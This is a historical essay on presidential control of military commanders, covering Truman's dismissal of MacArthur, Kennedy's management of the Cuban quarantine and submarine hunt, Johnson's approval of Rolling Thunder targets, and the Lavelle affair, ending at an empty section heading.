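Truman dismissed MacArthur without ruling out escalation. American officials had accepted for some time that they might bomb China in reply to an attack. According to the army's official history, reproduced by Korean War Online, the State Department wanted the French premier to know that the United States would bomb Manchurian bases if large-scale air attacks came from them. Preparations went further after the dismissal. Late in April the Chinese launched their ground offensive, and Truman sent more atomic-capable aircraft across the Pacific. General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received an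 order that, according to Dingman, gave him qualified authority to launch atomic strikes in reply to a major air attack from outside Korea. In early June American aircraft photographed airfields in Manchuria and Shantung to find targets. The expected air attack never came, and the bombs returned to the United States unused at the end of the month.

Within weeks, Washington had given Ridgway a form of the authority that it had hidden from MacArthur. Truman and the chiefs were willing to widen the war under certain conditions, but they would not let MacArthur, who wanted a wider war, decide when those conditions had been met.

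The Joint Chiefs' trust in later commanders also had limits. In February 1953 the commander in the Far East asked for permission to attack Manchurian air bases whenever he judged that Chinese air operations threatened his forces. The chiefs accepted his assessment of the threat but said he must report the facts to them before they would authorise an attack, according to records published by the State Department.

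### Did Truman dismiss him over the atomic bomb?

The official explanation for MacArthur's dismissal, given in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President* (1951), is that he could not give his "wholehearted support" to the policies of the United States and the UN. The White House released five documents to support this explanation: two orders about clearing public statements, the notice of Truman's planned announcement, MacArthur's ultimatum, and his letter to Martin. None of this supports the common story that Truman dismissed MacArthur because the general wanted to use atomic bombs. A government may have unpublished reasons, but the private record does not support that story either.

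In July 1950 MacArthur told General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, that the atomic bomb could cut off Chinese troops if they entered Korea. He later discussed atomic targets in China with his staff. But in December 1950, with his armies in retreat, he advised Washington to put off any decision on atomic weapons. In January 1951 he refused even to consider a proposal to bring them forward to cover a withdrawal. Acheson later claimed that MacArthur had thought in December that the bomb might be needed in North Korea. Dingman doubts this because the diary of MacArthur's air commander gives a different account.

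Truman and his advisers had also considered using atomic bombs. On the first evening of the war, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. When Vandenberg said that this would take atomic bombs, Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Two weeks later Bradley suggested putting atomic weapons at MacArthur's disposal, but the other chiefs set the idea aside, partly because they doubted MacArthur's judgement.

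The story linking MacArthur's dismissal to the atomic bomb may come partly from what he said afterward. When he met President-elect Eisenhower in late 1952, he proposed using atomic bombs to isolate the enemy forces in Korea if Moscow would not agree to a united, neutral country. In April 1951 the only link between the bomb and his dismissal was Bradley's argument that sending atomic weapons to the region made it more important to have a trustworthy commander.

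### The Senate hearings and the price to Truman

Truman had planned for the secretary of the army to tell MacArthur in person that he was dismissed. On the evening of 10 April the White House heard that the *Chicago Tribune* had the story, so it called reporters in at one the next morning. An aide to MacArthur heard the announcement on the radio and telephoned the general's wife, who told her husband.

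The public reaction to the dismissal was furious. American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* reports that 125,000 telegrams reached Washington within 48 hours and that the White House admitted its mail was running twenty to one against the president. On 19 April MacArthur told Congress that the Joint Chiefs had shared his views on how to fight China. Anyone who believed him would conclude that Truman had overruled the entire military leadership, and only the chiefs could convincingly deny MacArthur's claim.

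Two Senate committees held joint hearings on the dismissal from 3 May to 27 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The senators met in private and released censored transcripts. MacArthur testified for three days and said that his position and that of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were "practically identical". As proof he cited a paper of 12 January 1951 in which the chiefs had listed sixteen possible measures, including a naval blockade of China and the use of Chiang Kai-shek's troops.

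Marshall answered that the chiefs had written the paper when they thought the Chinese might drive the UN out of Korea, and that the measures were no longer needed once the front recovered. He also offered a less personal explanation of the quarrel. He said a field commander is responsible for one area and one enemy, while the president, the secretary of defense and the chiefs have to weigh that area against the rest of the world. This difference creates a principal-agent problem even when the commander is loyal.

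Bradley defended the administration's position, saying that MacArthur's plan would involve the country in "the wrong war" with the wrong enemy. The heads of the army, navy and air force supported the dismissal and also opposed the plan, though Time reported that they conceded the United States might one day have to try it.

American Heritage calls the chiefs' testimony "often glib and evasive", and Dingman's evidence supports this. A month earlier they had approved a paper urging preparations for action against China, and the State Department was now adding ideas much like MacArthur's to its revised Asia policy. So MacArthur was partly right about the chiefs. But they had wanted to prepare for a wider war and leave the decision to Washington, whereas he had campaigned in public to start one. No witness accused him of insubordination, the word Truman had used in his diary.

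Truman did not win the public argument. A Gallup poll in late May, after Bradley's testimony, found 19 per cent of Americans siding with Truman, 30 per cent with MacArthur and half undecided. The April telegrams had been much less favourable to Truman, but angry people are more likely to send telegrams than undecided ones, so the difference does not show how many minds the hearings changed. How much the dismissal itself hurt his popularity is also hard to judge, because his approval rating had already fallen from 36 per cent in January to 26 per cent in mid-March.

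Truman's policy survived MacArthur's dismissal. In June MacArthur began a speaking tour of Texas, attacking the administration in terms so extreme that he sounded like a candidate for office, and his influence faded. On 25 June Truman said he was ready to negotiate a settlement at the 38th parallel, and truce talks opened on 10 July.

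## Kennedy and the naval quarantine of Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Utz (1993) writes in *Cordon of Steel*, an official US Navy history, that the missiles, once ready, could have hit targets in most of the continental United States. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

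Kennedy personally decided which ships the navy would board. American and Soviet forces came closer to fighting underwater and in the air, where officers made decisions that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about.

### Leaving the next move to Khrushchev

Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff never stopped recommending it. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade would lead to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", in an exchange that History News Network quotes. Critics also objected that a blockade could keep more missiles out of Cuba but could not remove the ones already there. Kennedy himself doubted that it would be enough.

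The argument against bombing Cuba was that no one could predict what would follow. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) includes the handwritten notes of Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense. He reasoned that air strikes would kill Soviet technicians and force Khrushchev to "respond in kind", after which there was "no sure way of limiting conflict". He thought a blockade was more likely to lead to negotiations, though he conceded it would be slow and might make the United States look indecisive.

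Because a blockade affects a ship only when the ship reaches it, Khrushchev could turn his ships around without losing any, and Kennedy would have to consider force only if they kept coming. Calling the operation a "quarantine" also helped. Pocalyko (1987), an American naval officer, points out that a blockade is technically an act of war, so announcing one would have obliged Moscow to respond. A quarantine involved the same naval operations but let the Soviet Union choose whether to treat them as war. Kennedy also set no deadline when he announced it.

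Bouchard also credits the quarantine with giving leaders time to intervene, because stopping and searching merchant ships is slow, whereas an air battle may be over before leaders hear of it. He thinks Kennedy sensed this advantage rather than worked it out. He is more critical of Kennedy's advisory group, the ExComm, which discussed military operations in great detail but seldom looked more than one step ahead and had no agreed plan for what to do if the quarantine failed.

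### Running the line

Kennedy sent his orders through the chain of command, never directly to a ship. They went through Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy. Anderson passed them to Admiral Robert Dennison, who commanded the Atlantic forces from Norfolk, Virginia, and Dennison passed them to Vice Admiral Alfred Ward at sea. The White House could listen to the ships by voice radio and probably asked for details now and then. Dennison recalled telling stations in Washington to get off his circuits.

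Kennedy and McNamara exercised most of their control in advance, by reviewing the navy's written orders. Captains were to hail a ship by any available means and then fire a warning shot across its bow. If that failed, they could use minimum force, aiming at a non-vital part such as the rudder. If a crew organised resistance to a boarding party, the navy would destroy the ship. Captains also kept their usual right of self-defence. Most of these rules came from existing navy manuals, with more emphasis on caution. The one major change to the navy's plan was to take fuel off the list of prohibited goods.

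Twelve destroyers took up stations on an arc 500 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, beyond the range of Cuban aircraft. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, later wrote that on 23 October the president ordered the line moved in from 800 miles to give Khrushchev more time. The political scientist Graham Allison knew that the line had stayed at 500 miles and concluded that the navy had resisted the order.

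Bouchard shows that the quarantine line was at 500 miles from the start and did not move until 30 October. McNamara saw the ships' positions on the navy's charts every day, so the navy could not have disobeyed in secret. Bouchard thinks the most likely explanation is that Kennedy asked for a delay, and McNamara achieved it by forbidding the navy to board ships before they reached the line.

The quarantine began at ten in the morning on Wednesday 24 October. Kennedy had approved the first boardings, and the navy was waiting for the *Gagarin*, a suspected arms carrier, and the *Poltava*, which it thought might be carrying missiles. Neither ship arrived. According to the CIA, the suspect ships had turned back at about noon on 23 October, before Kennedy signed the quarantine proclamation.

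When the first reports of this reached Kennedy on Wednesday morning, he suspended boardings for at least an hour. He later had the fleet follow the Soviet ships without stopping them. Until that morning, he had approved a list of ships and left the navy to board them. From midday on Wednesday, no naval commander could board a ship of any nationality on his own authority.

Early on 25 October the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the quarantine line, identified itself to an American warship and reported that it was carrying petroleum. Some advisers wanted to stop it to show resolve. Kennedy let it through to give Khrushchev more time. Petroleum was not on the list of prohibited goods, so he could do this without weakening the quarantine. He also let an East German passenger ship pass.

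Kennedy had to show that the navy would stop a ship, and he chose the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, because boarding it would enforce the quarantine without putting armed Americans on a Soviet ship. On 26 October, sailors from the destroyers *John R. Pierce* and *Joseph P. Kennedy* searched the *Marucla*, found nothing prohibited and let it continue.

Kennedy had picked the ship, but the officers at the scene followed a navy manual when they boarded it. Ward and Dennison's headquarters asked occasional questions by radio while the White House listened in silence. The navy boarded no other ship at sea during the quarantine.

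### McNamara and Anderson

McNamara and Anderson both remembered a confrontation at the Pentagon that week, but their accounts have little else in common.

McNamara told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, in an interview that he went up to Flag Plot, the navy's operations centre, at about ten at night, probably on the Tuesday or Wednesday. A Soviet ship was due at the quarantine line within a day, and he asked Anderson what he would do when it arrived. Anderson said he would hail it, presumably in English. If it did not stop, he would signal with flags, then fire across its bow, and then through its rudder.

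McNamara asked what kind of ship it was. Anderson said it was a tanker and admitted that it might catch fire. McNamara replied that they were trying to convey a political message, not start a war. He said that nobody would fire without his permission, and that he would not give it before talking to the president. Anderson was furious. He said that the navy had run blockades successfully since the days of John Paul Jones, a hero of the American Revolution, and would run this one successfully too if McNamara did not interfere.

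In Anderson's account to Pocalyko, McNamara and Gilpatric arrived in the late afternoon or early evening of Wednesday 24 October. McNamara began asking highly classified questions in front of people who were not cleared to hear the answers, so Anderson took him into an "inside 'sanctum'" and had everything explained to him. As they left, Anderson said, "you go back to your office, and I'll go to mine", adding that they would take care of things. He did not realise at the time that this had annoyed McNamara. His account does not mention a tanker, warning shots or John Paul Jones.

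Anderson complained that McNamara wanted him to check whether each ship had a Russian-speaking officer aboard. Anderson had ordered Dennison to arrange this and thought that was enough. But McNamara had reason to ask, because two captains on the quarantine line told Bouchard that they had no interpreter.

*The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013), an article in the *Naval War College Review*, places some of the events that damaged McNamara and Anderson's relationship in the Intelligence Plot. This was a separate room next to Flag Plot that belonged to the Office of Naval Intelligence. It fits Anderson's description of an inner sanctum better than McNamara's description of a room with more than thirty admirals in it. The first signs that Soviet ships had halted were reaching Washington on those two days, so the men may have quarrelled over intelligence as well as the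 use of force.

The day, the room and the subject of the quarrel all remain in dispute, and neither McNamara nor Anderson is a neutral witness. McNamara put the line at 600 miles and said the destroyer involved was the *Kennedy*, which suggests he had mixed the boarding of the *Marucla* into his account. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by History News Network, called McNamara's recollection of the crisis "a self-serving travesty". Anderson also had reason to play down the quarrel, since President Kennedy did not reappoint him in 1963 and many people blamed his relations with McNamara.

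One part of McNamara's story matches the documents. The steps he attributed to Anderson, from the warning shot to the shot at the rudder, were in the fleet's orders, which followed plans McNamara had approved. If he remembered the conversation roughly correctly, he realised what those orders allowed only when he imagined a captain applying them to a tanker. Bouchard calls this danger an "unanticipated authorised action", and in this case McNamara would have caught it in time.

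### Political messages and the safety of ships

Anderson said in his oral history that he had wanted a "firm impediment" to stop McNamara or anyone else from directing ships and squadrons. He and other officers objected that a commander must know who is giving him orders, but the White House would ignore an operation for days, suddenly take it over and then lose interest. Officers also wanted to take precautions in case the Soviets started shooting, while the civilians worried that they would look like preparations for an attack.

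The civilians replied that Moscow would read each encounter as a message from Kennedy. McNamara told WGBH that he greatly respected the military, but this operation was unique and had to be controlled as the president wanted.

The evidence does little to support the claim that this supervision left ships unprotected. Vice Admiral John Hayward, who commanded a carrier group south of Cuba, told Bouchard that he had authority to fire on any Cuban aircraft approaching his ships and had instructed his crews accordingly.

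The navy had a stronger case on communications. *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how Europe's leaders lost control of events in 1914, had impressed Kennedy. He therefore refused to carry out even the early stages of the prepared plan for invading Cuba, and authorised the preparations piece by piece. This avoided committing him to the plan's timetable, but headquarters had to send long special orders instead of a short message to execute the plan.

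Kennedy's efforts to control events closely weakened the communications he relied on to do so. The radio system could not cope, and some of the most urgent messages took up to 48 hours to arrive. Captain Donald Lassell, who ran the patrol in the Florida Strait, sent an order recalling his ships from less than 150 miles away, and it took 38 hours to get through. If he had not also sent word by helicopter, no ships would have patrolled between Cuba and Florida for the first day and a half.

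### The submarines

Kennedy worried early on about a clash with a Soviet submarine. On 23 October, according to the National Security Archive, he called the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks meant to force submarines to surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed "noise type" attacks with practice charges, which were unlikely to cause damage.

McNamara then asked the navy how a ship could signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The navy had no standard signal, so its staff invented one. A ship or aircraft would drop four or five small explosive charges, sometimes with a coded sonar signal, and the submarine was then supposed to surface on an easterly course. The United States published the procedure on 25 October. Apart from these signals, the crews followed their normal peacetime procedures.

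Surface ships used hand grenades because they did not normally carry practice charges. Several American commanders hunting submarines never received the message about the new signals. Aircraft carried live homing torpedoes. The navy could order this on its own authority, and Bouchard could not establish whether Kennedy knew about it.

Robert Kennedy later suggested that the president used the hunt for Soviet submarines to put more pressure on Khrushchev. If so, this was brinkmanship as the strategist Thomas Schelling described it. Anderson said that McNamara wanted to use the hunt to send political signals, but two other officers who worked closely with the civilian leaders denied this.

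In Pocalyko's retelling of Robert Kennedy's account, the president asked on 24 October whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a submarine. McNamara answered that the danger to American ships was too great. On this question the civilian in charge put the safety of the ships first, as the navy wanted.

The Americans did not know that each of the four diesel submarines the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October American destroyers and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, in the western Atlantic. It had been submerged for a long time, its batteries were running down, the heat inside was extreme and it could not contact Moscow.

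The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-interception team. He said the explosions made the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, think war might have begun, and that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. The popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond what Orlov reported.

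Other Soviet submariners have questioned his story, including Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. He said that American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby, and that a dazzled captain could have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. The submariners also disagreed about whether a captain could use the nuclear torpedo without an order from Moscow.

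American sources give a much calmer account. The officers Bouchard questioned said nobody fired a weapon at any submarine. One destroyer commander hunting B-59, which the navy tracked as C-19, asked to drop full-size depth charges at a distance as a stronger signal, but his superior refused. The searchlights, at least, are plausible, since a Soviet merchant captain mistook an American patrol plane's photography light for an attack on his ship.

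Bouchard thought Moscow had probably told its submarines to obey the American signals, because all of them surfaced fully. Soviet submariners later said they had never received the instructions, which would mean they did not know that the procedure Kennedy and McNamara had carefully devised was a signal.

Orlov's account may be exaggerated, but the danger existed regardless. Nobody in Washington knew that a submarine captain who mistook a practice depth charge for an attack could respond with a nuclear weapon.

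### Two U-2s on 27 October

On the same day, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed over Soviet territory. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, was collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect nuclear tests, and he lost his way when the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

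Maultsby got away and nobody fired. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the intruding plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy had given no order that led to this encounter, and he could do little by the time he heard about it.

A second U-2 was photographing Cuba that day when a Soviet missile shot it down and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals in Cuba, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, had ordered the launch after failing to reach their commander. Moscow had not approved it, and the Soviet defence minister later told them they had been too hasty. Kennedy's advisers had no way of knowing this. According to Bouchard, the United States does not appear to have asked for an explanation or received one.

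Kennedy's policy, set on 23 October, was that if hostile fire clearly brought down a U-2, his advisers would recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. The decision was his, and he delegated it to McNamara only if he was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. Because the policy treated an attack on a missile site as retaliation rather than self-defence, no commander could order one. This was the tightest restriction on American forces in the crisis, and it left the unarmed pilots who had to keep flying over Cuba exposed to fire.

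When this situation arose, Kennedy held back. Cuban gunners had also fired at low-flying navy aircraft that day, and McNamara argued forcefully that if the attacks continued, the United States would have to destroy the island's air defences. Kennedy had just sent Khrushchev a letter proposing a settlement and wanted to give him time to answer, although he knew that more pilots might die because of the delay.

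On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade the island and a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

Bouchard calls the decision not to retaliate probably one of the most important of the crisis. Kennedy had reserved that decision for himself beforehand, which mattered because the air force had a plan to destroy a single missile site on two hours' notice. If a commander had been free to use it, American bombs could have killed Soviet soldiers before Khrushchev replied.

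### How much Washington controlled

Allison and others described a White House that bypassed the chain of command and told local commanders how to run their operations. Bouchard found this account greatly exaggerated. Apart from boardings and retaliation against Cuban air defences, Kennedy and McNamara mostly watched in case they had to step in, and left less sensitive operations to the military.

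The civilians did not choose systematically what to watch. They followed the quarantine, the reconnaissance flights, the bomber alert, the invasion preparations and any ships close to Cuba. They regarded the submarine hunt as a supporting operation, although it brought American and Soviet forces into closer contact than anything else at sea. They could probably have followed the hunt by radio in real time, but there is no sign that they did.

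Bouchard concluded that American forces rarely departed from Kennedy's strategy, and that the navy never did so seriously. His evidence about the American side still looks sound. But he wrote in 1988, before the Soviet submariners told their stories, and believed that the diesel submarines had no nuclear role. His warning that forces on the scene react to each other independently of their leaders fits the case of the submarine B-59 better than his reassuring verdict on the hunt for it.

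He also credits much of the calm to Khrushchev, who recalled the suspect ships before the navy could stop them, and to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, who mostly avoided provoking the Americans. Dennison said the quarantine had succeeded without being tested.

The crisis did not test how long commanders would have tolerated Kennedy's restraint. Eliot Cohen, whose case for close civilian supervision drew on other wars, suspected that civilian leaders would have given commanders far more of what they wanted if ships had sunk or many aircraft had been lost.

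## Johnson's approval of bombing targets in Vietnam, and the military backlash

From March 1965 to October 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson wanted the North's Communist government to stop supporting the war in South Vietnam, but he did not want to draw China or the Soviet Union into the war. He tried to supervise the bombing of hundreds of targets for three and a half years, a much larger task than supervising the boarding of a few ships for a few days, as Kennedy had done. According to *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson 2000), an official US Air Force history, no earlier president had involved himself so closely in choosing targets.

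American aircraft flew roughly 300,000 attack sorties (flights by a single aircraft) in the campaign, and more than 900 aircraft did not return. They dropped 643,000 tons of bombs, a figure that *Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016) takes from the commanders' own report. North Vietnam did not give way, and many officers blamed the president's restrictions. Their resentment shaped American military thinking for decades.

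### How a target reached the president

Before the campaign began, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a list of 94 targets: 82 fixed sites and 12 stretches of road or railway. The air force wanted to attack them quickly and hard with B-52 heavy bombers, but Johnson refused. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, explains that the chiefs believed only dramatic force would affect North Vietnam's will, while most civilian officials preferred to increase the pressure slowly and let the enemy worry about what was coming.

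The Seventh Air Force in Saigon, the Pacific Command in Hawaii and the Joint Chiefs each kept their own target list. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who ran the Pacific Command, lobbied Washington for better targets and kept asking for the ones it had refused. A committee of the Joint Staff made recommendations. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, cleared a selection with the State Department and took it to Johnson, often at a Tuesday lunch with Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. McNamara estimated how many civilians might die in each strike and described any other risks. Johnson would approve perhaps a dozen targets, usually fewer.

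The lunches lasted about two hours. *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967), a note written at the time, lists no military officer among the usual guests. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, often had to learn what had happened from an air force colonel who worked at the White House. Historians know the later lunches better than the early ones. The LBJ Presidential Library (2025) holds notes of about forty-five lunches, written by an aide who began taking notes regularly only in July 1967.

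At first, Johnson's approval of a target lasted a week. He allowed only fighter-bombers, which could not bomb accurately through the cloud that covers North Vietnam in March, so some approvals expired before anyone could use them. In September 1965 he began approving some targets indefinitely, and in 1966 he replaced the weekly programmes with longer ones. By the end of that year he had approved more than 200 targets, though not all of the original 94. McNamara told Congress in August 1967 that the administration had authorised 302 of the 359 targets the chiefs then recommended.

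Most of the bombing did not need approval at the lunches. On "armed reconnaissance" missions, pilots could attack trucks, trains and small bridges that they found along approved routes or south of a line that Johnson moved north in stages. McNamara said that he and the chiefs disagreed about only 5 per cent of the sorties. In Feaver's terms, Johnson kept assertive control over the most sensitive targets and used delegative control for the rest.

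### The zones around Hanoi, Haiphong and China

Johnson exercised much of his control over the bombing through geographic limits. By the summer of 1967 there were three protected areas.

| Area | Restricted zone | Prohibited zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, the capital | 30 miles from the centre | 10 miles, first declared in December 1966 |
| Haiphong, the main port | 10 miles from the centre | 4 miles, declared in June 1967 |
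| Chinese border | 25 to 30 miles deep | None |

In the restricted zones, pilots could attack only targets and routes that Washington had released, but they could shoot back at anti-aircraft guns. In the prohibited zones, Johnson had to approve every strike himself, and pilots could not return fire.

On 24 August 1967, Johnson banned bombing within ten miles of Hanoi, two weeks after allowing it. Nobody told the commanders in the Pacific or their pilots why. He had imposed the ban because two Frenchmen working with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, hoped to take a peace proposal to the city. North Vietnam refused them a visit, left the proposal unresolved for two months and used the time to repair its bridges. Johnson had good reason to keep the peace effort secret, but for the airmen the ban meant having to destroy the same bridges again.

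The incidents that worried Washington most did not come from targets Johnson had approved. On 2 June 1967 an American pilot strafed a Soviet ship, the *Turkestan*, in the port of Cam Pha and killed one of its crew. His acting wing commander destroyed the gun-camera film. The State Department assured Moscow that no American aircraft had attacked a ship, but had to apologise after the Soviet ambassador reported that the *Turkestan* had docked with an unexploded American round. Later that month two navy fighters apparently strafed another Soviet ship at Haiphong, which led Johnson to declare the four-mile zone. In August a thunderstorm pushed two American bombers off course into China, where Chinese fighters shot them down.

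Neither Moscow nor Beijing widened the war over these incidents. Thompson writes that China's restraint in August made the administration more confident about bombing near the border.

### How real was the danger from China?

Johnson was a senator when Chinese armies entered the Korean War, and he supported Truman's dismissal of MacArthur. As president, he refused to invade North Vietnam or to bomb its cities the way Truman had allowed in North Korea.

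Early in Rolling Thunder, more than 100,000 Chinese labourers and anti-aircraft troops moved into North Vietnam to repair and defend its railways. The historian Chen Jian, who worked from Chinese sources, later put the total over several years at about 320,000, with 170,000 there at the peak in 1967. In 1965 China had also told Washington, through Pakistani and British diplomats, that it would not start a war with the United States, but warned that if the Americans brought war to China, the war would have no limits.

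This evidence supports Johnson's refusal to invade the North or to let aircraft attack Chinese territory. It is less useful for judging whether he could safely have closed Haiphong. President Richard Nixon mined the port in May 1972, and neither China nor the Soviet Union intervened. But Nixon had visited Beijing three months earlier and was about to visit Moscow, so his success does not show that Johnson could have done the same in 1965.

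Besides fearing escalation, Johnson wanted to keep the war out of the newspapers to protect his social programmes, and he worried about bad publicity from civilian deaths. Some targets stayed off the list for these reasons, so it is hard to say how much of his restraint had to do with China.

### The Stennis hearings

In August 1967 a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, chaired by John Stennis, questioned seven generals, three admirals and McNamara in closed session about the bombing. Johnson tried to soften the criticism by approving 16 new targets just before the hearings opened and 13 more during them. This fits the explanation for civilian deference favored in *Principals with Agency*, that opposing the military is politically damaging.

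The officers complained mainly that gradual bombing had given the enemy time to adapt. The services had asked from the start to attack North Vietnam's oil depots. By the time Johnson agreed, in the summer of 1966, the North Vietnamese had spread the fuel around the country in drums and small underground tanks and built up their air defences. When Senator Stuart Symington asked Sharp why he could not bomb Phuc Yen, the main fighter base, Sharp replied that he had not been given a reason.

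The chiefs wanted above all to close Haiphong, because most of North Vietnam's imports arrived there. McNamara answered that the Communist forces in the South needed less than 1 per cent of those imports, and that this amount could easily come ashore elsewhere or overland from China. He said bombing would not force North Vietnam to submit unless it targeted the population, which nobody at the hearings proposed. Senator Howard Cannon thought that if the problem was so hopeless, the United States might as well leave.

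The subcommittee sided with the officers and called on the government to "take the risks that have to be taken". Its proposals were milder than that language. It wanted the port of Haiphong closed, but it did not ask for area bombing of cities or for B-52 raids near them, and none of the officers had asked for B-52s there either. Johnson kept the port open but released more targets, and Wheeler began to attend his meetings on the bombing more regularly. Three months later Johnson announced that McNamara was leaving.

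### Would heavier bombing have worked?

The air force's official histories support the officers. In his foreword to *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), the service's chief historian complains of "so many restraints" and "so little effect". The air force is judging its own defeat here, but the case of the oil depots shows that delay did reduce what the bombing could achieve.

Mark Clodfelter, a former air force officer, gave the best-known reply in his 1989 book *The Limits of Air Power*. He argued that until 1968 the Communists in the South fought mostly as guerrillas, who needed few outside supplies and could avoid battle when they ran short. Bombing factories and railways could have little effect on such an enemy, no matter how early it began or how heavy it was. In 1972, North Vietnam invaded with tanks and artillery, which need fuel and shells every day, and American bombing was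 much more effective.

The numbers mostly support Clodfelter's view. By one American estimate, Communist forces in the South needed 15 tons of supplies a day from the North, while North Vietnam could import about 17,000 tons a day and was using only a third of that capacity. A big offensive needed far more, and by Hanoi's count its trucks tried to move 60,000 tons through Laos in the dry season of 1967–68. Heavier bombing might therefore have made that offensive harder to supply, but it could hardly have ended the insurgency. The new laser-guided bombs also explain part of the difference in 1972.

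H. R. McMaster, an army officer, shifted some of the blame to the generals in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). He accused Johnson and McNamara of deceiving Congress and the public, and the Joint Chiefs of going along with a strategy they expected to fail. He argued that rivalry between the services kept the chiefs from offering a common alternative. According to an official history of the Joint Chiefs, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the chiefs completed their change from "a body of warriors" into officers willing to defer to civilians when General Curtis LeMay retired as head of the air force in 1965.

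Eliot Cohen thought that Johnson and his advisers questioned the generals too little. They argued about whether to bomb individual bridges but did not make the army defend its plan for the ground war in the South, where most of the Americans died. His criticism is compatible with the officers' complaint, because Johnson could interfere too much in the details of the bombing and still fail to ask whether the war as a whole made sense.

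### The Lavelle affair

Johnson ended Rolling Thunder on 31 October 1968. Reconnaissance aircraft kept flying over the North, with fighter escorts in case the North Vietnamese opened fire. When General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force in July 1971, the rules let the escorts attack a missile or gun site that fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them. Officials called this a protective reaction strike. A tone in the pilot's headset warned him when a site's radar had locked on.

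Late in 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars, so that a missile crew could track an aircraft with data from elsewhere and switch on its own radar at the last moment, giving pilots almost no warning. Lavelle reasoned that the entire system was "activated" whenever an American aircraft crossed the border, so he could plan attacks in advance. The air force's inspector general later counted 147 sorties on 28 unauthorised missions, out of at least 25,000 sorties that Lavelle's command flew in those four months.

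On 23 January 1972 a crew returning from an attack on Dong Hoi airfield radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle, who was in the command post, said they could not report that. He later explained he considered the radar itself a reaction. His subordinates understood they had to report gunfire, so they began entering false details in the official reports while privately sending accurate ones to his headquarters. A sergeant who debriefed the crews wrote to his senator. General John Ryan, the head of the air force, then removed Lavelle, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him two ranks lower, as a major general.

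A Washington Post reporter, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, accused Lavelle of "taking a war into his own hands". Nixon's secret tapes later cast considerable doubt on this. On 3 February 1972 he told his ambassador in Saigon that General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior, "can hit SAM [surface-to-air missile] sites, period", and added, "Do it, but don't say it." Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, argues that this and other evidence clears Lavelle completely. In June 1972, according to transcripts in Moss and Nichter's *It's a bad rap for him*, Nixon told Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he did not want Lavelle "to be made a goat", but in public he said that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

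Clodfelter makes a strong case that Lavelle's superiors encouraged the strikes, but a weaker one that they authorized them. Lavelle said that Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, had advised him to make full use of the existing rules rather than ask for new ones. In December 1971 a general speaking for the Joint Chiefs told commanders that the chiefs would not question their aiming points. But Lavelle began the disputed strikes three months before Nixon's remark about missile sites, and Thompson finds that he increasingly attacked trucks and missile transporters. Decades later, Kissinger maintained that Lavelle never received a direct order (Los Angeles Times, 2011). That may well be true, since Nixon was trying to widen the bombing without leaving a public record.

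The written limits did restrain Lavelle to some extent. He left about 60 tanks alone just north of the border because he could find no reading of the rules that let him attack them. But the president privately wanted his commanders to do more than the rules plainly allowed, and a commander who has to guess whether to follow the president's wishes or the rules may choose wrongly. Nixon created the opposite of what Bouchard calls unanticipated authorised action by welcoming attacks that the orders did not clearly permit.

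The dispute over Lavelle's rank continued after almost everyone involved had died. President Barack Obama nominated him in 2010 for restoration to full general, but the Senate committee refused to vote. The leading senators said that declassified documents "contradict the conclusion" that he had authority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Justice Rejected*. The defence act for 2025 raised him one rank, to lieutenant general, after a review judged his service honourable only up to his appointment in Vietnam. Clodfelter objects that the reviewers had not seen essential papers that remained secret until late 2015.

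### From Weinberger to the present

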